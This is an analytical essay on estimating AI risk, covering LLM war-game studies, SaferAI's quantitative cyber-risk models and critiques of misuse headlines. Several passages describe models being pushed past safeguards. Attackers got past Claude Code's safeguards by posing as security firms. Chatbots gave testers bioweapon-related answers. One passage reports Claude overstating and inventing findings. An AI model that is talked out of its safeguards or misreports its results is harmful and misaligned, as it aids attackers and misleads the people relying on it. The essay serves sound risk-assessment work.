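The best-known comparison of AI with people is now mainly of historical interest, because it used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the US and China near Taiwan. The game had two rounds and 21 possible actions. The models played it separately, with one model simulating a whole team and its discussion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

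All three models were more likely than the experts to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts were to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. The simulated team members disagreed surprisingly little in their discussions. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to what the team did, so these models were poor substitutes for particular people.

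In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each of the 329 turns across 21 games, both sides chose simultaneously from a list of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents escalated to all-out war.

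The rules probably explain some of this aggression, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The 95% figure may also overstate actual use, because it seems to count every action ranked above tactical use, including a threat of a strategic strike.

The simulation had no human players, so it can't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. The models' behaviour would look alarming if human teams had used nuclear weapons in 10% of the same games, but ordinary if they had done so in 90%. Payne contrasts the models with real leaders, who have avoided doing so since 1945, but those leaders weren't playing a game for points.

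A simulation without people can still show what models are capable of, how they differ and what changes their behaviour. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. Still, an agency that tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline would have badly underestimated how often it reached that level in the others.

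A larger study found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Part of the gap arises because Payne's result counts games rather than decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, so even a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision would produce it in nearly half of all games.

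Inconsistency is the more worrying result for an agency. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. But the study by Jensen and colleagues has no human baseline either, and experts might also contradict themselves if asked five times.

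None of these war games compared officials who had an AI adviser with officials who didn't. Agencies need that comparison because the risk added by a model that often recommends nuclear threats depends on how much officials defer to it.

### Should the human process be the standard at all?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, reject average human performance as a standard for military AI. They argue that AI fails differently and less predictably than people do, and that engineers should therefore judge it as they judge other safety-critical machinery.

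In safety engineering, a society decides how much risk it will tolerate from a particular use, and engineers then have to show that the system stays within that limit. One common scale has four levels. The weakest allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10 times it is needed, and the strictest at most once in 10,000. With 60% accuracy, Maven would fail to meet even the weakest level if every misidentification counted as a failure, though human analysts might also fail to meet it.

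Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies are replacing these standards with looser methods that use the same terms. A traditional "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Companies have applied the term to vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a numerical limit. They also offer general tests of ability, which can't show that a system is fit for a particular mission. Aviation regulators, by comparison, don't certify "vehicles in general". Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies with a financial interest therefore end up deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

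The criticism of general tests is convincing. The evidence that looser methods are displacing military standards is weaker, since it consists largely of companies' published frameworks and a few government programmes. Rejecting the comparison with humans altogether goes too far. If the existing process kills more civilians than the AI-assisted one would, a fixed limit applied only to the new system would leave out the extra deaths caused by keeping the old one.

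An agency can use both standards. In the invented example, a limit of two severe errors per 1,000 sites would rule out the AI, no matter how many ordinary errors it prevented. A limit of one severe error per 2,000 sites would also rule out the existing process, which the agency would then have to fix.

### The cost of waiting

The opposing argument is that caution can also get people killed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by CNAS, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An aligned system is one that pursues the goals its operators intend. China's military is seeking to build language models into its own command and intelligence systems. If a rival's AI cuts the time available to respond to an attack from 20 minutes to 5, the existing human process will make more mistakes, and last year's error rate will be too low a baseline.

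This is a good reason to measure the harm caused by delay, but it doesn't show that every system is worth rushing, since a model that makes worse decisions faster is no advantage. CNAS accepts the need for urgency but warns that greater capability can make things worse if a system has learned the wrong goal, because a more capable targeting system would then find the wrong targets more effectively. Older automated systems also give reason for caution. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three allied service members.

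The argument from speed is strongest for tasks where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as translating routine documents, and weakest for choosing targets. For the dangerous tasks, an agency can shorten the delay by running the AI alongside its existing process during real operations and recording what it would have recommended, without letting anyone act on it. Analysts could then check the cases where the AI and the existing process disagreed first, since those are where the AI would have changed the outcome.

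## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

A test score measures how often a model completes certain tasks, not how much harm the model adds. When a model's score on a hacking test doubles from 40% to 80%, expected harm might stay the same if criminals could already do the newly solved tasks without the model, or rise tenfold if one of those tasks had been holding thousands of criminals back.

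To turn a score into a risk estimate, an analyst has to describe the route from the model to the harm and put a number on each part of it.

### Four factors

Multiplying attempts, odds of success and damage gives a crude estimate of expected harm. A more useful model splits the number of attempts into two factors, which makes four in all:

Expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance that each attempt succeeds × harm per success

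An actor is a person or group that would attempt the attack. Here is the calculation for one kind of cyberattack, with invented numbers:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 8 | × 1.6 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | × 1.1 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $31.7 million | × 3.2 |

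The marginal risk is $21.7 million a year. No factor rises by more than 60%, but the risk more than triples because the increases multiply. An analyst who measured only the chance of success and assumed nothing else changed would estimate the marginal risk at $5 million a year.

That mistake is easy to make, because evidence about how many actors there are and how often they attack has to come from police records, security companies and intelligence agencies, not from tests. The model counts actors and attempts separately because AI might tempt new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster.

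### Chains of steps

An attack's chance of success is hard to estimate directly because most attacks have several steps, and failing at one can end the attempt. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of a plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives less than a 1% chance that the whole plan works.

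| Seven steps in a row | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| Each step at 50% | 0.8% |
| One step raised to 90%, the rest at 50% | 1.4% |
| Every step raised to 65% | 4.9% |

The overall chance of success becomes six times as high if AI helps modestly with every step, but it less than doubles if AI helps a great deal with only one. Olvera concludes that an unskilled person will remain extremely unlikely to make a biological weapon even if AI helps with some steps, because so many of the others are physical and difficult.

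This argument holds when the difficulty is spread over many steps, but it fails when one step is much harder than the rest. If six steps each have a 90% chance of success and the seventh has a 2% chance, the whole chain succeeds 1.1% of the time. Raising the 2% step to 50% raises the total to 27%. The risk can also be large even when the odds are low, if a success would kill a great many people.

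These calculations are easy to abuse because the number of steps is partly the analyst's choice. Splitting the same seven steps into fourteen and giving each a 50% chance lowers the result to 0.006%, though the attack hasn't changed. When a 50% step is split into two equally likely steps, each should have a chance of about 71%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a related trade-off. Small steps are easier to estimate and show where AI helps, but a detailed list will miss some of the routes that real attackers could take.

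Multiplying the probabilities of each step also gives the wrong answer when the steps are not independent. Suppose half of all attackers are experts with an 80% chance of success at each of seven steps, and half are beginners with a 20% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives an overall success rate of about 0.8%. The actual rate is about 10%, roughly 13 times as high, and nearly all the successes come from experts.

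To avoid this error, the analyst can estimate the chance of passing each step among attackers who have passed the earlier ones. In this example, it is 50% at the first step, 68% at the second and 76% at the third, because experts make up a growing share of the remaining attackers. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes two more general tools. A Markov chain makes the chance of what happens next depend on the current state, such as "working" or "partly failed". A copula links several uncertain quantities so that, for example, extreme losses tend to occur together.

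Retries can change the result even more. If an attacker gets three independent tries at each 50% step, the chance of passing it rises to 87.5%, and the chance of passing all seven rises from 0.8% to 39%. But a failed try often sets the attacker back, even when there is no alarm to set off. Olvera points out that biological materials can degrade during a delay, and that someone who skips a check may discover the failure only three steps later. A retry also helps only if the first failure was due to chance. If a company keeps its backups offline, an intruder can't delete them over the network no matter how often he tries. The analyst must count retries only once, either in the chance of success or in the number of attempts.

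### How SaferAI built its estimates

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published one of the first systematic attempts to quantify these risks. Murray and colleagues set out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to cyberattacks.

The team began by choosing scenarios. It combined types of attacker, target and attack, removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and favoured attacks that had been common in the past and that AI seemed likely to help with. The nine remaining scenarios range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 who sends fraudulent emails to small firms, to a leading state's best hackers stealing designs from a weapons maker.

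For each scenario, the team then listed the attack's steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. In the published example, a gang of about ten people breaks into small and medium-sized companies, steals their data, encrypts their files and demands a ransom.

| Factor | Best estimate | Where it came from |
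|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | About 700 groups and individuals who use rented ransomware, cut down by assumptions about their size, targets and methods |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | Three rough calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Nine steps with chances of 50% to 90% each |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | An average ransom of $165,000 (most victims pay nothing) and $650,000 in recovery costs |
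| Expected harm per year | $102 million | The four factors multiplied |

Most of these inputs are rough; the number of gangs, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40. But the team could check the result against other data. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the members of these gangs, total ransom income would be about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million in actual payments that the analysis firm Chainalysis estimated for 2024. An outside specialist also reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the researchers gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test included only one reviewer.

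Next the team needed to link AI test scores to the factors. It considered about two dozen benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. *BountyBench* (2025) tests whether a model can detect, exploit or patch 40 known flaws in 25 real software systems. Companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty so that it could describe a model by the hardest task the model could reliably solve.

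Real models' results don't follow such a ranking exactly. The best system with published BountyBench results had detected five flaws, some ranked as easy and some as very hard. The team converted this result into a hypothetical model that could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

Experts then estimated how each level of ability would change each factor. Researchers use this method, called expert elicitation, when there is too little data to calculate an answer. A typical question was, roughly, "If this is the hardest task an AI can solve, and the gang has full use of that AI, how likely is the gang to get into the victim's network?" For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and then answered again so that they could correct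 misunderstandings without being forced to agree.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario, so the team didn't ask them to cover the other eight scenarios. Instead, it told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make those estimates as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

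### From separate guesses to a total

SaferAI combined the estimates using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each uncertain quantity to the quantities that depend on it. Each quantity has a set of probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the quantities that point to it. In the ransomware network, an arrow runs from the BountyBench result to the chance of breaking in. Entering a better result changes the chance of breaking in, which in turn changes the chance of overall success and the expected harm.

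A network can also show how steps combine. Suppose one way into a company works 30% of the time and another, independently, works 40% of the time. An attacker who needs both to work has a 12% chance of success, one who can try both but needs only one to work has a 58% chance, and one who can try only one has at most a 40% chance. An analyst who connects the steps incorrectly could therefore misjudge the attacker's chance by a factor of almost five.

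The computer then ran the model 100,000 times with random inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. In each run it picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the expected harm. Taking all the values in a run from the same expert preserves any tendency that expert has to be pessimistic or optimistic about everything. The spread of the results showed how uncertain the total was.

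### What SaferAI found

With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional rise was in email fraud by amateurs, because AI could already write convincing personal messages and gather information about victims. Neither the weakest nor the strongest attackers consistently gained most, and no single factor explained the increases.

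Estimated harm fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But SaferAI also found that the experts' ranges were narrower than the baseline's, with fewer very high values, which lowered the average. So the two decreases are weak evidence that AI made those attacks less harmful.

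The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between people and simulated experts. People's estimates of added risk were much higher, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The two sets of probability estimates were similar, with an average gap of 6% or less. But for quantities such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so two estimates that are each 70% lower make the total 91% lower.

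This disagreement affects the other eight scenarios, which had no human estimates. If the humans were right about ransomware, the results for the rest may be far too low. But nine volunteers could also have overestimated the danger, and nobody has yet checked either group's figures against real attacks.

Even the simulated experts' figures were very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025, their 90% range for expected harm ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, with a most likely value of $103 million. The similarity to the $102 million baseline doesn't mean that AI added nothing, because the two are different kinds of figure. The baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. SaferAI compared averages, which puts the same kind of figure on both sides.

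### Newer models

SaferAI's "current" level of AI is now 14 months old. It corresponds to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench and the 12.5% that an OpenAI coding agent using o3 scored on BountyBench. The website AI World reports that Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 100% on Cybench at the first attempt. Anthropic had already said that Cybench was no longer useful for tracking progress.

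There seems to be no published BountyBench score for a 2026 model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page has results for only ten AI systems. The three best models scored between 78% and 80% in November on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a different test of finding and patching bugs. Those scores are not comparable with the 12.5%, but they suggest that it is badly out of date. The Decoder reports the British AI Security Institute's estimate that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models could now complete tasks about eight times as long as in October 2025.

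SaferAI also made estimates for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In the ransomware scenario, this raises the simulated experts' most likely value from $103 million to $196 million a year, and the top of their range from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. The estimates for such an AI are now the relevant ones for factors linked to Cybench, such as the cost of recovery, but new test results are needed to know whether the same is true of factors linked to BountyBench, including the number of gangs and attempts.

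The method also can't measure further increases in risk once a model solves every task. Two models that both score 100% get the same risk estimate, even if one is far more dangerous. Epoch AI blames nearly solved tests for some of the confusion over Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. To tell such models apart, SaferAI would have to choose harder benchmarks and question its experts again. Questioning them took up to a month of part-time work for one scenario.

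### Are the numbers worth having?

The $102 million estimate rests on a series of guesses, so it is less precise than it looks. For example, changing the number of gangs from 10 to 20 would double it. SaferAI accepts much of this criticism and advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

Nine experts is also a very small sample, and it was not drawn at random from the profession. Some seem to have struggled with the task. One expert gave a value for the AI-assisted attack that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The five simulated experts agreed with one another more, possibly because they were all the same model.

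Adversaries also adapt. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both encrypt and steal its victims' files but now increasingly just steals them, so a risk model based on its old methods would soon be wrong. SaferAI did not model how defenders would respond to AI, because it judged that attackers probably adopt it faster. It also assumed that attackers could get around any safeguards. Both choices raise its risk estimates. For instance, if only half of the attackers could make full use of an AI model, the added risk might be about half as large.

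The most serious problem is rare catastrophes, for which there is hardly any data. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 successful attacks do $1 million of damage each and the remaining one does $10 billion. The average is about $11 million. An analyst with records of 100 attacks would have about a 90% chance of having no record of the $10 billion attack, and would then estimate the average at $1 million. SaferAI asked its experts to estimate averages, but it acknowledges that people find it hard to allow for extreme events when they do this, and it recommends modelling such events separately.

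One way to do that is to combine two distributions, as Perrier suggests. Most outcomes come from an ordinary distribution, which the analyst can borrow from a similar process with better records. A small share come from a second distribution that allows for enormous losses. This makes the assumption about disasters explicit, but someone still has to choose the size of that share. Past experience limits the choice only loosely. For example, twenty years without a certain kind of attack is compatible with a chance of up to about 14% a year.

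The risk of an attack that nobody has ever attempted is even harder to estimate. The baseline number of actors and attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. The analyst has to estimate the number of new attackers without data from past attempts.

SaferAI's main reply to these objections is that experts who give explicit numbers can see exactly where they disagree. If two people call a risk "significant", they may not notice that one means a risk ten times as large as the other does. Murray and colleagues add that numbers can turn out to be wrong, which makes it possible to improve them. If a model predicts that damages will rise tenfold and they don't rise at all, the modelers should re-examine their assumptions.

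The workshop supports the first part of this reply. The experts disagreed about whether AI would create more ransomware gangs. One argument was that the hardest step for newcomers is being accepted by a criminal group that rents out ransomware, and AI can't remove that step because it isn't technical. One such group had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some experts replied that new gangs could do without these groups, for example by using old ransomware code that is freely available. But a gang needs a name that victims recognise as a credible threat. Researchers could investigate whether new gangs need these groups by finding out who the new gangs are and how they got started.

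The second part is weaker. AI and cybercrime are both changing fast, so it will be hard to tell whether a rise in damages came from AI. Predictions about rare catastrophes could go untested for decades. The reply also depends on readers seeing the whole model. A minister who hears only "$102 million" can't question the inputs as experts can.

### Reporting a range

A decision-maker needs to know both the best guess and how likely the bad outcomes are. In the invented example at the start, expected harm was $10 million a year without AI and $31.7 million with it. Suppose the analyst is confident about the $10 million but less sure of the four numbers used to calculate the $31.7 million, and is 90% confident that each is between half and twice its estimated value.

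Multiplying the four lowest values gives $2 million, and multiplying the four highest gives $507 million. That range is too wide, because all four guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the 90% range is about $8 million to $127 million. Subtracting the baseline gives the marginal risk:

| Added harm per year | |
|---|---|
| Middle estimate (as likely to be too high as too low) | $22 million |
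| Average | $35 million |
| 90% range | −$2 million to $117 million |
| Chance that AI reduces harm | 9% |
| Chance of more than $50 million | 22% |
| Average of the worst 5% of cases | $181 million |

These figures are based on the assumption that each guess is equally likely to be too low or too high by the same factor. The average is well above the middle estimate because a guess that is four times too low leaves out far more harm than a guess that is four times too high adds. Marginal risk is a difference in expected harm, so the average is the right single number to report. Multiplying the best guesses would have understated the average by more than a third.

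The last two rows are the most useful for anyone worried about disasters. Murray and colleagues recommend claims of the form "an X% chance of more than $Y in annual damage". Perrier also suggests reporting the average of the worst cases, which financial firms call expected shortfall, because a range that stops at its 95% point doesn't show how bad the remaining 5% of cases could be.

The wording must specify what the percentage refers to. The 22% in the table is the chance that the average yearly harm from AI exceeds $50 million, given the analyst's limited knowledge. The harm in any one year will also depend on luck. A type of attack that does $5 billion of damage once a century averages $50 million a year, but does no damage in most years.

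The baseline is uncertain too. Not knowing how many gangs exist makes both totals uncertain, but much of that shared uncertainty should cancel out in the ratio between them. In each random run, the analyst should use the same number of existing gangs for both totals and record the difference and the ratio. SaferAI calculated its published ranges by comparing the varying totals with a single average baseline, so the ranges partly reflect uncertainty about crime in general and may make AI's effect look more uncertain than it is.

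A short report to a decision-maker could read: "With the models available in December 2026, AI adds an estimated $35 million a year to expected losses from this kind of attack. There is a 9% chance that it reduces losses and a 22% chance that it adds more than $50 million." The report should also name the guess that adds the most uncertainty and say what evidence would reduce that uncertainty. If that guess is the number of new gangs, another hacking benchmark won't help much, so the money would be better spent on studying criminals.

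## Checking a headline against the evidence

Few people will ever read a risk estimate with a range attached. Most learn about AI's dangers from news reports, which usually leave out the baseline. Six steps catch most of the problems:

1. Find the primary source. News reports often summarise other news reports, and details change along the way.
2. Identify the comparison. "AI helped" means little until the reader knows what people would have used instead. Many reports make no comparison at all.
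3. Separate the output from the outcome. An output is what the model produced, such as a set of instructions. An outcome is what then happened in the world, such as a theft or an injury.
4. Ask who measured it and what they gain. A motive doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to want outside evidence.
5. Ask how many cases failed. Ten successes in twelve tries and ten in ten thousand can produce the same headline.
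6. State what would change the conclusion. If no evidence could change it, it probably didn't come from evidence.

The steps apply just as much to reassuring stories as to alarming ones.

### Chatbots and biological weapons

In April 2026 The New York Times reported that chatbots had told scientists how to make and spread biological weapons. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reprints the story in full. Experts who test models for AI companies had shared more than a dozen conversations. One tester, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask and had explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it on a public transit system.

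Google replied that its chatbot's answers contained publicly available information and were not harmful. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all said the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. The local news site SFist attributed both of these different defences to all three companies. In the original story, Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford argued instead that plausible-sounding text is very different from what a person would need to act.

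The Times made no comparison, and nobody had given the same questions to people with only a search engine. Google did make a comparison in its reply, but it compared the wrong things, because an attacker may still fail to find public facts and fit them together. A search engine would have been least likely to give Relman the part of the answer that disturbed him most.

The Times asked seven experts to read the transcripts. One found some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Another, the bioweapons specialist Jens Kuhn, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists, who may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one. These informed opinions about the outputs support worrying more about trained people, the group researchers have tested least, than about novices.

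Readers also don't know how many conversations ended in a refusal. If the testers got 15 alarming answers from 20 attempts, the safeguards hardly worked, but if they got 15 from 15,000, the safeguards stopped 99.9% of attempts. Even that might not be enough, because someone who made 1,000 independent attempts at those odds would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The company could ban that person long before then, so the risk depends partly on how well it monitors accounts.

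Everyone involved had some interest in the outcome. The companies were defending their products. Kevin Esvelt, the geneticist who supplied several of the conversations, wants the industry to restrict much more biological information, and he has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The newspaper had a good reason to withhold the most dangerous details, but without them outsiders can't judge whether the companies or the experts are right.

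The closest the story comes to reporting an outcome is an arrest in India. Police in Gujarat accused a physician of trying to extract the poison ricin for a terrorist attack, and an investigator said he had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. OpenAI said that, based on public reports, he had asked for information already available online. The case shows that a suspected attacker used AI, but not that AI helped him make progress. Evidence that he had been stuck until a chatbot solved his problem would show that it did.

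The conversations show that safeguards on some public models failed when experts pressed the models. They don't measure how much risk the models add. A planning study that compared biologists with and without a chatbot would come closer to measuring that.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, logged the story in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards as *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), with an AI-written summary. A researcher who counts such entries will partly be counting press coverage.

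### "No significant uplift"

Press accounts of the Active Site trial have the opposite problem. Hindustan Times reported that AI gave novices "no significant uplift" and that four people with AI completed the core tasks, one fewer than in the control group. Both statements are correct, but the article gave no confidence interval, and most readers will take "significant" to mean "important". The article would have been clearer if it had said that the trial was too small to tell whether AI helped.

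The Times went further in its chatbot story, reporting, apparently about the same trial, that AI "isn't particularly helpful" for the range of complex tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. But the trial's failure to find a clear difference doesn't show that there is none. The title of one response to the trial, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, fits the totals but is easy to read as a claim about AI in general.

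Hindustan Times published its account under the headline "How AI tools could enable bioterrorism". Readers would come away alarmed if they read only the headline, or reassured if they remembered only the phrase "no significant uplift". The full article was more balanced than either. It quoted Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, who thought nobody should dismiss the fact that any novices had succeeded. He has a point, but five of the nine who succeeded had no AI, so their success is evidence of what novices can do without AI rather than of what AI adds.

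The useful check on a null result is whether its confidence interval includes an effect large enough to matter. If a much larger trial gave a confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.1 for the risk ratio, "AI barely helped" would be a fair headline for the models and tasks in that trial.

### A spy campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an attack on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and got past its safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent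 two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work AI did, not the attacks' success rate or the increase in harm. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five of the 30 targets, about 17% were breached. Nobody has published what the same group would have achieved without AI.

The figure could still imply a large increase in the number of attempts. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, and their time is the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The true gain was probably smaller, because the hackers had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

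Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this one. A single campaign by a well-resourced state group is weak evidence for that.

The 13-page report gave outsiders little to check. It named no victims and contained no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that other organisations can search for on their own networks. SC Media objected that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group, and noted that no government agency had publicly backed the attribution. Anthropic's interests were mixed. Admitting that spies had used its product was embarrassing, but the report also let it promote Claude's abilities and urge defenders to adopt AI.

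A year later, no government or victim seems to have publicly confirmed Anthropic's account. MITRE ATT&CK now lists the campaign and calls the group's link to China likely, but its entry appears to repeat that account rather than add a second source.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that the campaign's methods had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This is better evidence about less experienced groups, though it comes from the same company. It is also easier to check because the report includes indicators of compromise, as Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. One of the report's cases, in which Russian-linked hackers hijacked hotel Wi-Fi, overlaps with an investigation Microsoft published in July. Microsoft's work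 supports the claim that the hacking happened, but doesn't by itself confirm how much of it Claude did.

The later cases make the November report more believable than it was when it came out, but the 80% to 90% figure is still Anthropic's own estimate. An independent investigator with access to the logs could confirm or correct it.

### The 80% that wasn't

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four were at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-driven software for assessing cyber risk. The press repeated the number. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic wasn't theoretical, and TechRadar titled its article *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*.

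The paper's claim was different from the headline. Siegel and colleagues attributed 80.83% of the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI". They identified gangs that used AI and then counted all of those gangs' attacks. By that method, if a gang used a chatbot once to polish an email, all of its attacks that year could be counted as AI-driven.

The evidence that the gangs used AI was also poor. Gooding (2025), in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware*, found that the paper never defined "AI-enabled" and that the US government advisories it cited did not mention AI. Siegel and colleagues gave the 2017 malware WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks.

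The paper's 80% figure seems to be the share of ten gangs' attacks that eight of those gangs carried out, with all other gangs excluded. The paper gives a total of 2,811 recorded attacks and attributes 2,272 of them to AI-enabled gangs. But a table near the end lists ten gangs whose attacks for 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Leaving out two of them, Play with 340 attacks and Medusa with 199, gives exactly 2,272. The table's heading describes all ten as associated with AI, which would have made the figure 100%. Anyone repeating the 80% figure could have found this by adding up the numbers in the table.

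In late October 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of these gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan then took the paper down, with a note that it was being updated. Siegel said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". That position is reasonable, but it is odd because Siegel had just published a measurement to two decimal places. MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, an article on its website. No revised version seems to have appeared.

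The withdrawal doesn't show that the true share was close to zero. Beaumont said he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, but a gang that drafts its emails with a chatbot may leave no sign of it. Gooding cites a 2025 report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which found criminals using AI for phishing and imitating voices but did not support the 80% claim.

Things have also changed since 2024, so a bad statistic about that year doesn't show how common thefts using AI are now. In one theft that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI agents did nearly all the work as suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

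### Why headlines mislead in both directions

Reporters and companies pick vivid cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Choosing cases this way makes sense for warning people, but it produces a very unrepresentative sample. Martin notes that Anthropic published no figures on the overall scale of misuse, so readers can't tell whether the cases came from dozens of malicious operations or from thousands.

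Companies also choose what to disclose. A company that searches hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will get worse headlines than one that doesn't look. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, warned that some coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew of the attacks only because Anthropic had investigated. If nobody encourages or requires companies to share such findings, he said, "they'll stop". A reader who judged companies by their number of bad headlines could trust the most secretive one. Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to detect because their makers can't monitor them, and misuse that goes undetected or undisclosed makes AI look safer than it is.

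Finally, a story about a chatbot that teaches skills relevant to biological attacks can exaggerate the danger by leaving out motive. Many people have such skills and never use them for harm, which doesn't make the news. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The Times counts only a few dozen worldwide since 1970, most of them fairly small.

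A history without attacks is reassuring only while the number of people capable of one stays about the same. Suppose one skilled person in a million would attempt an attack. With 100,000 skilled people, the expected number of attackers is 0.1, so there will probably be none. If AI gave the same skills to ten million more people with the same inclinations, the expected number would rise to about 10. The earlier years without attacks would have given no warning of this, because they reflected how few people had the skills. These numbers are invented, and current AI is far from giving anyone all the skills for a biological attack.

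### What a headline is good for

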